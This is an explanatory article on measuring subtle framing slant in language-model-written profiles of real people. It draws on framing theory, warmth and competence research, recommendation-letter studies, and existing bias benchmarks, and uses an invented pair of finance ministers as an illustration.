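# Measuring Subtle Framing Slant in Model-Written Text About Real People

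## What framing slant is and why a single text cannot show it

Framing slant is a systematic difference in how texts present one group of people and another, where the relevant facts about those people do not explain the difference. Every sentence can be true, because the slant comes from which facts the writer chose, where they appear and how they are worded. Researchers have long looked for it in news reports, recommendation letters and encyclopedias. They now also look for it in the output of language models, which generate text from patterns learned from very large collections of writing. People use these models to write biographies, profiles and summaries of real politicians, experts and business leaders. For example, a model wrote the articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025.

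### Two finance ministers

An invented pair makes the idea concrete. Hanna Reske and Jonas Tolk are finance ministers of two similar countries, and their records are identical. Each holds a doctorate in economics, worked at the central bank for eleven years and took office in 2021. Each drew up the budgets that brought the deficit down from 6 to 3 per cent of national income. Each reached a pension agreement with the unions after four months of talks, and each withdrew a fuel tax in 2022 when people protested. Both have two children. Colleagues describe both as warm, approachable, shrewd and determined. Suppose a model writes these profiles:

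> Hanna Reske, a mother of two, became finance minister in 2021. Warm and approachable, she spent four months listening to the unions before they accepted a pension reform. Protests forced her to withdraw a fuel tax in 2022. The budget deficit has fallen from 6 to 3 per cent of national income during her time in office. Reske holds a doctorate in economics and worked at the central bank for eleven years.

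> Jonas Tolk, an economist with eleven years at the central bank behind him, has halved the budget deficit since he became finance minister in 2021. Shrewd and determined, he won the unions' agreement to a pension reform in four months. He withdrew a fuel tax in 2022 after protests.

Neither profile contains an error, and both are friendly. They differ in four respects.

| What can differ | Reske | Tolk |
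| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | Kind, with one clear defeat ("forced her to withdraw") | Admiring from the first sentence; the same defeat gets a neutral verb |
| Trait words | "warm", "approachable" | "shrewd", "determined" |
| Competence attributions | The deficit "has fallen", with nobody credited | He "has halved" it and "won" the unions' agreement |
| Choice and order of facts | Children first, deficit fourth, doctorate last | Central bank and deficit first, no children |

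Tone is how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards the person it describes. A trait word ascribes a lasting quality to a person. A competence attribution is a statement that a person has or lacks ability, skill or achievement. Grammar alone can add or remove one. The two deficit sentences rest on the same figures, but the minister does something only in Tolk's. A doubt-raiser is a phrase that weakens an endorsement by hedging, faint praise or an irrelevant remark, as in "She has proved surprisingly capable." Neither profile contains any doubt-raisers.

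A simple count of positive trait words would give a tie here, two against two.

### Framing, applied to a person

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, set out to define "frame", a word that had been used for years without an agreed meaning. In his definition, to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in a text so as to promote a particular reading of the subject. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can make a fact more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar cultural symbol. They can make it less salient by leaving it out, and Entman holds that omissions may matter as much as inclusions. Writers therefore frame a person or event by selecting some aspects and making them more prominent, which guides how a reader judges the same facts.

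Entman's main evidence that framing affects readers is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200, 72 per cent chose it, compared with 22 per cent when told that 400 would die under an identical programme.

In Entman's account, frames have four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest remedies. His example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and support for the other side as the remedy. Entman had political issues in mind, but the functions also apply to a portrait of a person with some adjustment. The problem becomes what the person's career is about, which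 is a hole in the budget for Tolk and a series of people to be won over for Reske. The cause becomes whoever brought about the results. The moral judgement is mostly in the trait words. The remedy is the least obvious function because a biography rarely recommends anything, but a reader still comes away with an idea of what the person is fit for, such as a bigger office or a role smoothing relations. The writer of a recommendation letter does this openly. Entman adds that many sentences perform none of the four functions and that a frame need not contain all of them, so there is no reason to expect a full set in a five-sentence profile.

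He warns that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. He also warns that coders who only add up positive and negative statements, as in the two-against-two tie, treat them all as equally influential, whatever their position or prominence, and so may misreport what most readers take away.

### Warmth and competence

A slant by gender or by region can consist entirely of compliments, because "warm" and "shrewd" are different kinds of praise. Social psychology has a fairly settled account of the difference. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argue that people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and whether the stranger can act on those intentions (competence). Many groups are stereotyped as high on one and low on the other. Elderly people and housewives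 are seen as warm but not competent, and career women as competent but not warm. People rate women in general very positively, but mainly for warm qualities. In a study of Central and Eastern Europe that Fiske and colleagues cite, 37 of 58 national stereotypes were similarly mixed.

A parallel vocabulary uses the terms agency and communion, which the psychologist David Bakan coined. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (2016) defines agentic content as qualities that matter for reaching goals, such as ambition or capability, and communal content as qualities that matter for social relationships, such as friendliness or fairness. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, who were proponents of five competing models, later reconciled them in *Navigating the Social World* (2021). Their combined model keeps two main dimensions with two facets each. "Getting ahead" divides into ability (competent,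 efficient) and assertiveness (assertive, confident), and "getting along" into friendliness (friendly, sociable) and morality (trustworthy, sincere).

When scoring texts, it helps to treat ability and assertiveness separately. Agentic language shows a person leading, deciding, asserting or initiating, while communal language shows a person helping, caring, cooperating or maintaining relationships. Saying that a minister "forced through a reform that collapsed within a year" is agentic but doesn't credit the minister with skill, so competence attributions need their own count.

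Models vary these registers by gender in at least one related task. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that persuasive messages written for women scored higher on communal language and messages written for men scored higher on agentic language. Those messages address people rather than describe them, so the finding is a reason to examine profiles but doesn't show whether profiles differ in the same way.

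Praise for warmth alone can also lower a person's apparent competence. In *The innuendo effect*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012) asked 139 students to imagine two group members describing a candidate called Pat. Some read that Pat had made a very positive overall impression, and others read that Pat seemed "very nice, sociable, and outgoing". The students rated how competent the speakers seemed to find Pat, and the average was 5.02 out of 7 after the general praise and 4.18 after the warm praise. In a later study, new readers judged descriptions that earlier participants had written. In an academic setting, a woman's competence rating was 3.78 when the writers had heard only about her warmth and 5.40 when they had heard neutral praise. A man's rating was no lower after warm praise (4.74) than after neutral praise (4.57). Each of these groups had only about twenty readers, so the difference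 between the sexes is less certain than the basic effect.

*With Heart and (No) Mind?* (Koch and Obermaier, 2016) applied the test to politics. Students read a press release of about 300 words on a fictitious new committee member, Matthias Vogt. Those who read that he was likeable, warm-hearted and friendly rated his competence at 2.72 out of 5, against 3.15 among those who read nothing about his character. In a second experiment with 307 people, the loss of perceived competence made participants somewhat less willing to vote for him. Vogt is a man, so praising only warmth can hurt men too. Such praise becomes slant when one group receives it more often than another group with the same record.

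### Errors, insults and differences that the facts justify

Anyone with Reske's CV could catch the error if the model had given her nine years at the central bank instead of eleven, but that check would not catch slanted framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from summaries of BBC articles. The human-written summary reported that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary of the same article spoke of a growing scandal. Both can fit the facts, and the usual automatic measures of summary quality, which look at factuality, coherence and coverage, barely detect the difference. The study tested 27 systems, the newest from the GPT-4 generation, and several large models framed more often than the human writers did. In political news, where about 53 per cent of the human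 summaries were framed, nearly all the more capable models had higher rates. The study covers events rather than portraits of people, and current models may behave differently, but it shows that accuracy scores cannot replace a check on framing.

Open insult is even easier to distinguish from framing slant. A filter for abusive language would correctly flag nothing in either minister's profile, because every phrase in both is polite.

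Framing slant is hard to distinguish from differences that the facts justify. If Reske had doubled her country's deficit, her profile ought to read differently from Tolk's. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), a study of Wikipedia, found more about family and relationships in women's biographies than in men's. A subtler finding was that Wikipedia's editors tended to use abstract terms for the positive aspects of men's lives and the negative aspects of women's. The study attributes some of the differences between biographies to history and social context and others to the editors. It also found that the women who had articles were, on the whole, more notable than the men, so the two groups differed in notability as well as gender.

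*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians and found that Grokipedia places liberals further left and conservatives further right than Wikipedia does. The classifier it used cannot distinguish a text that takes a senator's side from one that merely describes the senator's positions at greater length. A gap like this may reflect framing slant, but we can't conclude that it does until someone rules out the facts as its source.

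### Why it takes a set of texts

Reske's profile, read without Tolk's, describes her as warm and attributes this to her colleagues. A reader can't tell from the profile whether the word is slanted, because that depends on what the model would have written about a man with the same record. Careful definitions of bias include this comparison. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes a definition under which attention to looks, family or likeability is gender bias when it distracts from competence or actions and "would be unlikely for another gender in the same role", a condition that a single article cannot establish.

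The pair of profiles cannot show slant either, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. A second request might have produced a shrewd Reske and an approachable Tolk. Larger samples make it easier to distinguish slant from chance. Suppose a model uses "warm" for 30 per cent of female ministers and 18 per cent of comparable male ones. In ten profiles of each, it would describe about three women and two men as warm, a gap that chance often produces. In 300 of each, the counts would be about 90 and 54. If the model treated both groups alike, and the profiles were independent of one another, a gap that wide would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

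A single text also cannot show that a model is free of slant. The model behind these numbers does slant, but it still calls 54 men warm and leaves the word out for 210 women, so someone defending it could cite many genuine counterexamples.

### What real people add

Reske and Tolk are invented, so their records can be identical, and many tests of language models use invented characters for that reason. A model has usually already read something about a real person. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that training data seem to cover a significant share of the parliament's members, but some groups better than others. What a model has learned about someone can affect even a narrow task. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) had models classify the sentiment expressed towards named people. Jacinda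 Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, scored +0.12 and the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen scored −0.28. The study used fictional names as a control group, and some of those also leaned positive or negative. A test with invented characters can therefore detect reactions to a name, but not the effect of what a model has learned about a real person's career.

Real people also have different records. No man has had Ardern's exact career, for example, so much of the work is choosing whom to compare with whom.

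Framing slant can harm a real person's reputation. *What did Elon change?* (2025), an analysis of Grokipedia, examined the entries on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, and found alleged controversies more prominent there than on Wikipedia. The introduction to Jayapal's entry mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". These two entries were among the least similar to their Wikipedia counterparts, so they illustrate what selection and placement can do, but not how often it happens. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) measured the share of sentences in an article's opening section that express praise and the share that dwell on controversy. Both shares differed from Wikipedia's for particular people, while the overall narrative stayed close to Wikipedia's. Other AI systems cite Grokipedia, so a change in emphasis there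 can spread further.

### The steps of an evaluation

The evaluator first decides which groups to compare and which differences to look for, and writes both down before generating any text. The evaluator then chooses people, usually for a matched comparison, which uses real people from different groups who are alike in office, career, prominence or other relevant facts. The model gets the same request about each person several times in every language of interest. The evaluator records refusals, since a model may decline or evade the same request more often for one group than for another (asymmetric refusal). Some requests should include a dossier, a fixed set of facts about a person that the model gets as its only source. A dossier allows a name swap, a test that changes only the name and the gender or region cues. The texts are then scored by counting trait words, rating sentences for tone,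 agency and competence, and coding which facts each text selects, stresses and omits. Human coders do part of this, and an LLM judge, a language model used to rate or label texts, can do the rest if its labels agree well enough with theirs. The evaluator then tests whether each gap could be due to chance and reports its effect size, which is how large the gap is. The evaluator checks any remaining gap against people's actual records and against a reference text, another text about the same person such as a Wikipedia article, to estimate how much of the slant came from the model's sources and how much the model added. Finally, the evaluator states a conclusion limited to the models, groups, languages and kinds of text in the test.

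## What studies of recommendation letters and political news say to look for

Recommendation letters are much like the profiles that models write. Each describes a real person with a record, and nearly all are favourable, so any slant has to show in the kind and degree of praise. Over the past two decades, researchers have counted words and coded phrases in more than 20,000 letters. Most of the features an evaluator might measure come from these studies, although several that stood out in one set of letters did not appear in the next. Studies of news coverage of politicians add features that letters lack, such as discussion of a candidate's chances of winning.

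### Letters for medical faculty

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003), a study of 312 recommendation letters for people hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 89 were for women, 222 for men and one for a couple. Men wrote 85 per cent of the letters. The study's "doubt-raiser" category covers negative remarks, hedges, unexplained comments, faint praise and irrelevancies, such as the remark that a male applicant "is very active in church".

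| Share of letters with at least one | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt-raiser | 24% | 12% |
| "Grindstone" word ("hardworking", "diligent", "thorough") | 34% | 23% |
| "Standout" word ("superb", "outstanding", "exceptional") | 63% | 58% |
| "Accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
| "Compassionate", or a remark on relating well to others | 16% | 4% |
| Gendered noun ("lady", "gentleman") | 10% | 5% |
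| Title other than "Dr" | 3% | 12% |

The table shows nearly equal figures for standout words because it records only whether a letter contains one. Among letters with at least one, those for men averaged 2.0 and those for women 1.5. About half the letters for each sex mentioned "research", but among those that did, 62 per cent of the letters for men mentioned it more than once, compared with 35 per cent of the letters for women. An evaluator who records only presence or absence would miss both gaps.

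Two further measures concern content more than vocabulary. Trix and Psenka listed what followed "her" and "his". The most common groups were "her training", "her teaching" and "her application" for women, and "his research", "his skills and abilities" and "his career" for men. They also looked for letters of minimal assurance, which leave out the writer's relationship to the applicant, any specifics of the record, or any evaluation. Fifteen per cent of letters for women and 6 per cent of letters for men were of this kind. A word list would miss these letters because they are defined by what they leave out.

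The study is a better source of hypotheses than of estimates. The researchers did the coding themselves and knew each applicant's gender. They drew up some of the word lists after seeing which words differed between the sexes, so those lists were bound to show a gap in the same letters. The counts are also small. 24 per cent of 89 letters is about 21, and these are not independent cases because each applicant had roughly three letters. The researchers also could not tell whether the women had done less research or held fewer titles, a question they raise themselves.

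### Fixed word lists

Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007), in *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation*, used software to count words in 886 letters written for 235 men and 42 women who had applied for chemistry and biochemistry posts at a large American research university. Their lists covered standout, grindstone, ability, teaching and research words. The letters for men and women were more alike than different, with no gap in ability words, achievement, research or tentative language. The exception was standout words, which were more frequent in men's letters. Letters with many standout words also tended to have more ability words and fewer grindstone words, so the lists partly measure the same thing.

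A word list can miscount even though software applies it the same way to everyone. The standout list includes any word ending in "est", which would catch "honest" and "interest" as well as "brightest". The ability list includes words that begin with "natural", which could match "natural products" in a letter about a chemist. Such errors make real gaps harder to detect if they affect both groups equally, and can create false gaps if one group works more in a field whose ordinary vocabulary is on the list.

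*Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) is the main test of agentic and communal language. It examined 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior posts in one American psychology department. Its word lists came from earlier theory rather than from the letters. The communal list includes "warm", "helpful", "tactful" and "nurturing", and the agentic list includes "assertive", "ambitious", "independent" and "intellectual". Letters for women contained more communal adjectives and letters for men more agentic ones, after controlling for publications, honours, teaching and years of training.

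The agentic half of that result is less certain. A second, broader agentic measure, which counted words such as "earn", "know" and "think", showed no difference between women and men, although a broader communal measure, which counted references to other people, including family and colleagues, did. Both kinds of adjective are also rare. Communal adjectives made up 0.69 per cent of the words and agentic adjectives 0.81 per cent, or about five and six respectively in a 700-word letter. At those rates, a 150-word profile written by a model would contain about one of each, so an evaluator needs a great many profiles to detect a difference.

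Researchers also disagree about which list a word belongs on. Kaplan (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used a communal list from a review of medical letters that includes "conscientious", which Trix and Psenka classify as a grindstone word. A phrase like "strong interpersonal skills" is communal in meaning, but "skills" would match a list of ability words. Two studies that both report a gap in communal language may therefore have counted rather different things.

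### Doubt-raisers under blind coding

Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, reused the same 624 letters to test doubt-raisers more strictly. They removed every sign of the applicant's and the writer's gender, then had three trained coders rate and count negative remarks, hedges, faint praise and irrelevancies. The coders agreed well. The analysis adjusted for ten characteristics of the applicant and the letter, including publications, the rank of the applicant's university and the letter's length.

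Letters recommending women still had more doubt-raisers than letters recommending men, but the gap was much smaller than in 2003. At least one doubt-raiser appeared in 54 per cent of women's letters and 51 per cent of men's, and two or more appeared in 13 per cent of women's and 7 per cent of men's. Women's letters averaged 0.69 doubt-raisers and men's 0.55, a difference of about one for every seven letters.

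| Share of letters with at least one | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faint praise | 30% | 24% |
| Hedge | 20% | 15% |
| Negative remark | 14% | 10% |
| Irrelevancy | 12% | 16% |

The first three types showed a statistically significant gap in the adjusted analysis. Irrelevancies did not, and by this simple count they were more common for men, so it makes sense to score the four types separately.

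These coders found a doubt-raiser in about half of all letters, whereas Trix and Psenka found one in about 15 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the difference between psychologists and doctors, but the instructions to coders probably matter too. A raw rate from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for another, and only differences between groups coded in the same way are very informative. An experiment in the same paper found that some doubt-raisers lower readers' opinions of an applicant, so they are worth coding.

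### Rating the whole letter

A letter can contain a hedge and still be glowing, so Dutt, Pfaff and colleagues (2016) rated whole letters as excellent, good or doubtful in *Gender differences in recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience*. An excellent letter presented the applicant as a potential leader in the field or as superior to other students, and a good one praised solid work without going that far. The study covered 1,224 letters for 452 applicants, from recommenders in 54 countries. One author rated all the letters after an assistant had blacked out names, pronouns and other identifying details. A second rater labeled 150 of them and agreed substantially with her.

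Excellent letters made up 24 per cent of the men's letters and 15 per cent of the women's. Doubtful letters were rare for both (3 and 2 per cent). The paper says women were "only half as likely" as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one, based on an odds ratio of 0.50, adjusted for letter length and the recommender's region and gender. Odds ratios sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. Going by the percentages, a woman's letter was about three-fifths as likely as a man's to be excellent.

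This is the largest gap that any of the blind studies found. It lies between good and excellent letters, so counting negative remarks would miss it. But Dutt and colleagues had no data on the applicants' qualifications, which weakens the finding. They argue that female applicants from around the world are unlikely to have been less qualified than the men. That is plausible, but fellowships that accept under 4 per cent of applicants could attract different mixes of women and men for many reasons.

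Neither this study nor the 2018 study of doubt-raisers found that the gap depended on whether a man or a woman wrote the letter. Balancing a model's source texts by the writer's gender might therefore reduce slant less than one would hope.

### Studies that find little or nothing

In *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, Ceci, Kahn and Williams (2023) reviewed this literature as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree examine the evidence together. They concluded that women and men in academic science were at parity in recommendation letters, as in grant funding and journal acceptances.

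Recent medical studies have mixed results. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (2026) covered 431 letters for applicants to neurology training and found no significant gender differences in its main analysis. In a breakdown by the writer's academic rank, the only difference was among full professors, who used more gendered language in letters for men. A single result from several subgroup comparisons is weak evidence, since some comparisons will come out significant by chance.

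*Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* examined 1,318 letters for women and men with similar exam scores, grades and activities. It found differences in four of the categories its software scores: "authentic" style, leisure, feeling and biological processes. None of these is obviously praise, although a study of urology letters had also found a more "authentic" style in men's letters.

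By contrast, the systematic reviews of medical letters that Kaplan summarises consistently report more agentic and achievement language for men and more communal language for women across specialties. *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, by Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, had the largest sample of all, with 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 candidates on the economics job market. It found that women's letters used more grindstone terms and at times contained less praise for ability.

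These findings conflict less than they seem to, because two letters can be equally favourable overall and still differ in the way the economists found, with one stressing diligence and the other talent.

Studies do not show a consistent difference in length between letters for men and letters for women. In the medical school sample, letters averaged 253 words for men and 227 for women, and very short letters were more common for women. The geoscience letters averaged 457 words for both, and in the psychology sample the letters for women were slightly longer. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants*, which covered 1,707 letters, found lengths of 518 words for men and 492 for women, but the men also had higher exam scores.

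### Guessing gender from a letter

Another approach is to drop the lists and test whether a program can tell letters about women from letters about men. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, using 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme. They replaced names with placeholders and male words such as "he" and "father" with their female counterparts, then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender from the resulting text.

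The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of up to 68 per cent, but a program that answered "male" every time would score 69, because men were the subject of 69 per cent of the letters. The runs that reached 68 or 69 per cent used de-gendered letters with the most telling words also removed, and in those runs the model did no better than chance at separating the two groups. On the ordinary de-gendered letters, accuracy was 61 to 63 per cent. The best model recognised 40 per cent of the letters about women and 74 per cent of those about men, an average of 57 where guessing gives 50, so the letters do carry a faint trace of gender.

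Even wording that strongly indicated an applicant's gender would not establish unequal praise. "Military" and "combat" were associated with men, and "children" and "humanitarian" with women. Such words may reflect what applicants had done, and mentioning army service does not make a letter more admiring. Some of the praise words also ran against the older findings, with "outstanding" and "research" somewhat more characteristic of women's letters and "good" and "great" of men's.

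Text can be slanted even when a classifier barely beats chance. Suppose a program labelled a letter "woman" if it contained a doubt-raiser and "man" otherwise. At the 2003 rates, 24 per cent of women's letters and 12 per cent of men's contained one, so the program would correctly label 24 per cent of the women's letters and 88 per cent of the men's. That averages 56 per cent, even though doubt-raisers were twice as common in the women's letters. Classifiers are useful for finding candidate words, which someone then has to read in context.

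### News about politicians

*Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* (Van der Pas and Aaldering, 2020) combined many studies of how the media cover women and men in politics. Women received less coverage than men in countries with proportional elections, but not in majoritarian systems, where voters choose between individual candidates in a district. Coverage of women gave more attention to their appearance and personal life, and was more negative about their chances of winning. The evidence that coverage linked politicians to gender-stereotyped traits and policy issues was weaker.

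Mentions of family and appearance are the best-supported features to look for in text about politicians, and the Wikipedia study of women's biographies also supports looking for family. In profiles of people already in office, the nearest equivalent to viability is speculation about whether a minister will keep their post or be promoted.

*Political Leadership in the Media* (2020), by the same two researchers, Aaldering and Van der Pas, uses a set of traits that suits ministers better than lists made for scientists. The study used automated content analysis of Dutch newspapers to track five leadership traits: political craftsmanship, vigorousness, integrity, communicative skill and consistency. Male politicians received more coverage of these traits than female politicians, mainly outside election campaigns. Craftsmanship and vigorousness correspond roughly to ability and assertiveness, and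 integrity to morality. Consistency has no counterpart in the letter studies, but it matters in politics. The profiles of Reske and Tolk, for example, differ in whether they make the minister look weak or flexible over the fuel tax.

### Foreign leaders

There is little evidence on how framing varies by region, because research on foreign news has dealt mostly with countries, wars and disasters, and much less with how reporters portray comparable leaders from different parts of the world. Entman compared American coverage of two airliner shootings and found that the media treated the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner in 1983 as a moral outrage, and the American destruction of an Iranian one in 1988 as a technical failure. An evaluator could look for the same contrast in profiles by coding whether a text attributes a bad outcome to a leader's character or to circumstances. But two events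 in one country's media cannot show how large the difference would be between profiles of, say, African and European finance ministers.

Dutt and colleagues found that recommendation letters from the Americas averaged 561 words and letters from South Asia 275, with no regional difference in tone. The difference in length is between the writers rather than the people they describe, but it matters for a model because its sources on an Indian minister may follow different conventions from its sources on a Canadian one. In the psychology letters, one recommender remarked that a man's accent was less thick than those of many others from a similar background. A regional comparison should have a separate code for such remarks, though none of these studies counted them by region.

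### Features to measure

The ratings below concern human writing about women and men. For regional comparisons, every feature is untested or nearly so.

| Feature | What to record | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standout words | Every occurrence, including repeats | Moderate: more for men in the medical school and chemistry letters, but "outstanding" leaned towards women in anaesthesiology |
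| Ability words | Words such as "talented" and "brilliant", checked in context | Weak: no gap in chemistry, an occasional one in economics |
| Grindstone words | Words such as "diligent" and "hardworking" | Moderate: more for women in medicine and in the large economics sample |
| Doubt-raisers | Negative remarks, hedges, faint praise and irrelevancies, each separately | Moderate for a small gap: it shrank sharply under blind coding |
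| Communal words | Words such as "warm" and "helpful" | Moderate: more for women in psychology and in medical reviews |
| Agentic words | Words such as "assertive" and "ambitious" | Weak to moderate: the psychology result depends on the list |
| Overall endorsement | Whether the text places the person among the best | Moderate: one large blind study, without data on qualifications |
| Family and appearance | Mentions, and how early they come | Strong for politicians, thin for letters |
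| Viability | Judgements of a politician's prospects | Fairly strong for candidates, unclear for office-holders |
| Leadership traits | Credit or denial of each of the five traits | Limited: mainly Dutch newspapers |
| Length | Words per text, and the share of very short texts | Weak: gaps are small and change direction |

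## What existing benchmarks measure and what they miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, used to compare models. Several benchmarks measure gender or political bias in what language models write, but the best-known ones do not test whether a model describes comparable real people differently. Readers can quickly judge whether a test fits by checking whose gender or region it varies. Some tests vary the gender or region of the person using the model, and others vary that of a speech's author or an invented character. Of the benchmarks below, only BOLD, which dates from 2021, has models write about real, named women and men.

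### Regard and BOLD

Early tests gave a model the start of a sentence and scored how it continued. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) used ten openings, five about occupations ("The woman worked as") and five about respect ("The man was known for"). Two models completed them for women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. The study scored the completions for "regard", or how favourably a text leads readers to see the group it mentions. It defined bias as one group receiving more negative or fewer positive completions than another.

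Regard differs from sentiment, the general mood of a text. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is cheerful but lowers the reader's opinion of XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but raises it. When people labelled completions for both qualities, the labels correlated at 0.95 for the respect openings but only 0.70 for the occupation openings. Sentences about jobs convey status more through facts than through adjectives. Political biographies do too, so a sentiment score is probably a poor guide to the regard they convey.

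GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was more negative about men after openings about respect and about women after openings about occupation, where "prostitute" came up often. So the direction of the bias depended on the opening even in this first test.

Regard's main weakness for studying profiles is that it puts all praise on one scale, so calling Reske "warm" and Tolk "shrewd" could produce the same score. Its automatic classifier was also trained on only 212 labelled sentences, and it classified just under 80 per cent of 30 others correctly.

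*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) takes its prompts from English Wikipedia instead of using ones written for the benchmark. Each of the 23,679 prompts is the first six to nine words of a sentence, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". The 3,204 gender prompts are all about actors and actresses, so that differences between occupations are not mistaken for differences between the sexes. Software scored the continuations for sentiment, toxicity, regard and emotional wording, and scored Wikipedia's own sentences as a human-written reference.

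Sentiment and regard scores gave conflicting results on which sex was portrayed less favourably. Overall, 6.9 per cent of texts about men had negative sentiment, compared with 4.7 per cent of texts about women. But texts about men had positive regard more often than texts about women in every source, including Wikipedia.

| Share of texts with positive regard | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia's own sentences | 37.8% | 31.1% |
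| GPT-2 | 21.8% | 18.6% |
| CTRL, writing in the style of opinion posts | 26.5% | 16.2% |

The Wikipedia row matters most for an evaluator because it shows that the gap in the human text was twice as wide as GPT-2's three-point gap. Without that comparison, GPT-2 would appear to have added the gap itself. CTRL, another early model, widened the gap. The toxicity measure was of little use because software flagged under 0.5 per cent of texts from any source.

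BOLD did not match its actors and actresses on fame or career, so some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the people. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that BOLD covers only English and depends heavily on Wikipedia. BOLD also has no set of politicians from different regions. It tests how a model finishes a sentence, but people now ask models for whole profiles, so a good BOLD score is weak evidence about the profiles a current model would write.

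### Guessing gender and votes in the European Parliament

*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) builds the EuroParlVote benchmark from about 22,000 speeches by members of the European Parliament. In one task, a model reads a speech and guesses whether a man or a woman gave it. In the other, the model plays the member and says whether it would vote for or against the proposal. Some of these prompts state the member's gender, truly or falsely. Bias here means making more errors about women, or predicting votes less accurately when the prompt calls the speaker a woman. Neither task asks the model to describe the politicians.

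The five models guessed the speaker's gender correctly 60 to 65 per cent of the time, little better than always answering "male", since men gave 59 per cent of the test speeches. Llama 3.2, a small open model, misidentified 71 per cent of the women as men and 18 per cent of the men as women. In the voting task, Mistral Large predicted 78 per cent of votes correctly when told that every member was a man and 71 per cent when told that every member was a woman. GPT-4o's results barely changed.

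These are errors a model makes when interpreting text, and they may have little to do with how it writes about people. A model could guess every gender and vote correctly and still describe the women as warm and the men as shrewd. It could also guess badly and still write fair profiles, since a request for a profile normally reveals who the person is.

A follow-up, *ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025), comes a little closer to trait words by examining the reasons GPT-4o gave in 792 cases where it was confident but wrong. "Assertive" appeared as a sign of a man in 515 of them, and "empathetic" as a sign of a woman in 148. The model also tended to associate economic subjects with men and human rights with women. The counts cover only mistakes, so they don't show how often the same cues led to correct guesses, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The reasons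 are still a useful source of words and topics to check in profiles.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's largest published study of gender and race bias, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if users with different first names had sent them. An LLM judge decided whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by steering Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. The study subtracted pairs with the reverse pattern to allow for chance.

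Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs overall. Story writing had the highest rates, above 2 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The overall rate can therefore be low even when the rate in open-ended writing is higher, and profiles are also fairly open-ended.

The test can't settle whether profiles are slanted, because it changes the name of the user rather than the name of the person being described. A footnote in the study gives the example of a user called Lakisha who asks for a reference letter for Emily, and notes that the conversation affects Emily as well. A test of framing slant would have to change Emily's name instead of Lakisha's.

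Eloundou and colleagues also had a model search thousands of answers for features that were more common for one group, such as simpler language. This part of the method would transfer well because it can find differences that nobody thought to put on a word list. However, the features it found did not always match what human raters saw, and the LLM judge agreed with people less closely about racial stereotypes than about gender ones. An evaluator comparing regions would probably need more human checking.

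OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias by varying the politics of the request. In its 2025 evaluation, OpenAI gave its models about 500 questions, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative, and graded the answers for faults such as expressing the model's own political opinion or covering only one side. In its 2025 test, Anthropic used pairs of requests, such as requests to argue for a Democratic policy and for its Republican counterpart. A grader checked whether the model was equally helpful with both, so a full essay for one side and a thin or reluctant one for the other would count as a failure.

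Anthropic gave three Claude 5.5 models a score of 99 per cent on its even-handedness test in October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. The site did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. It then tried 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and an outside judge found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That is too few pairs to confirm a figure like 99 per cent, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8 per cent.

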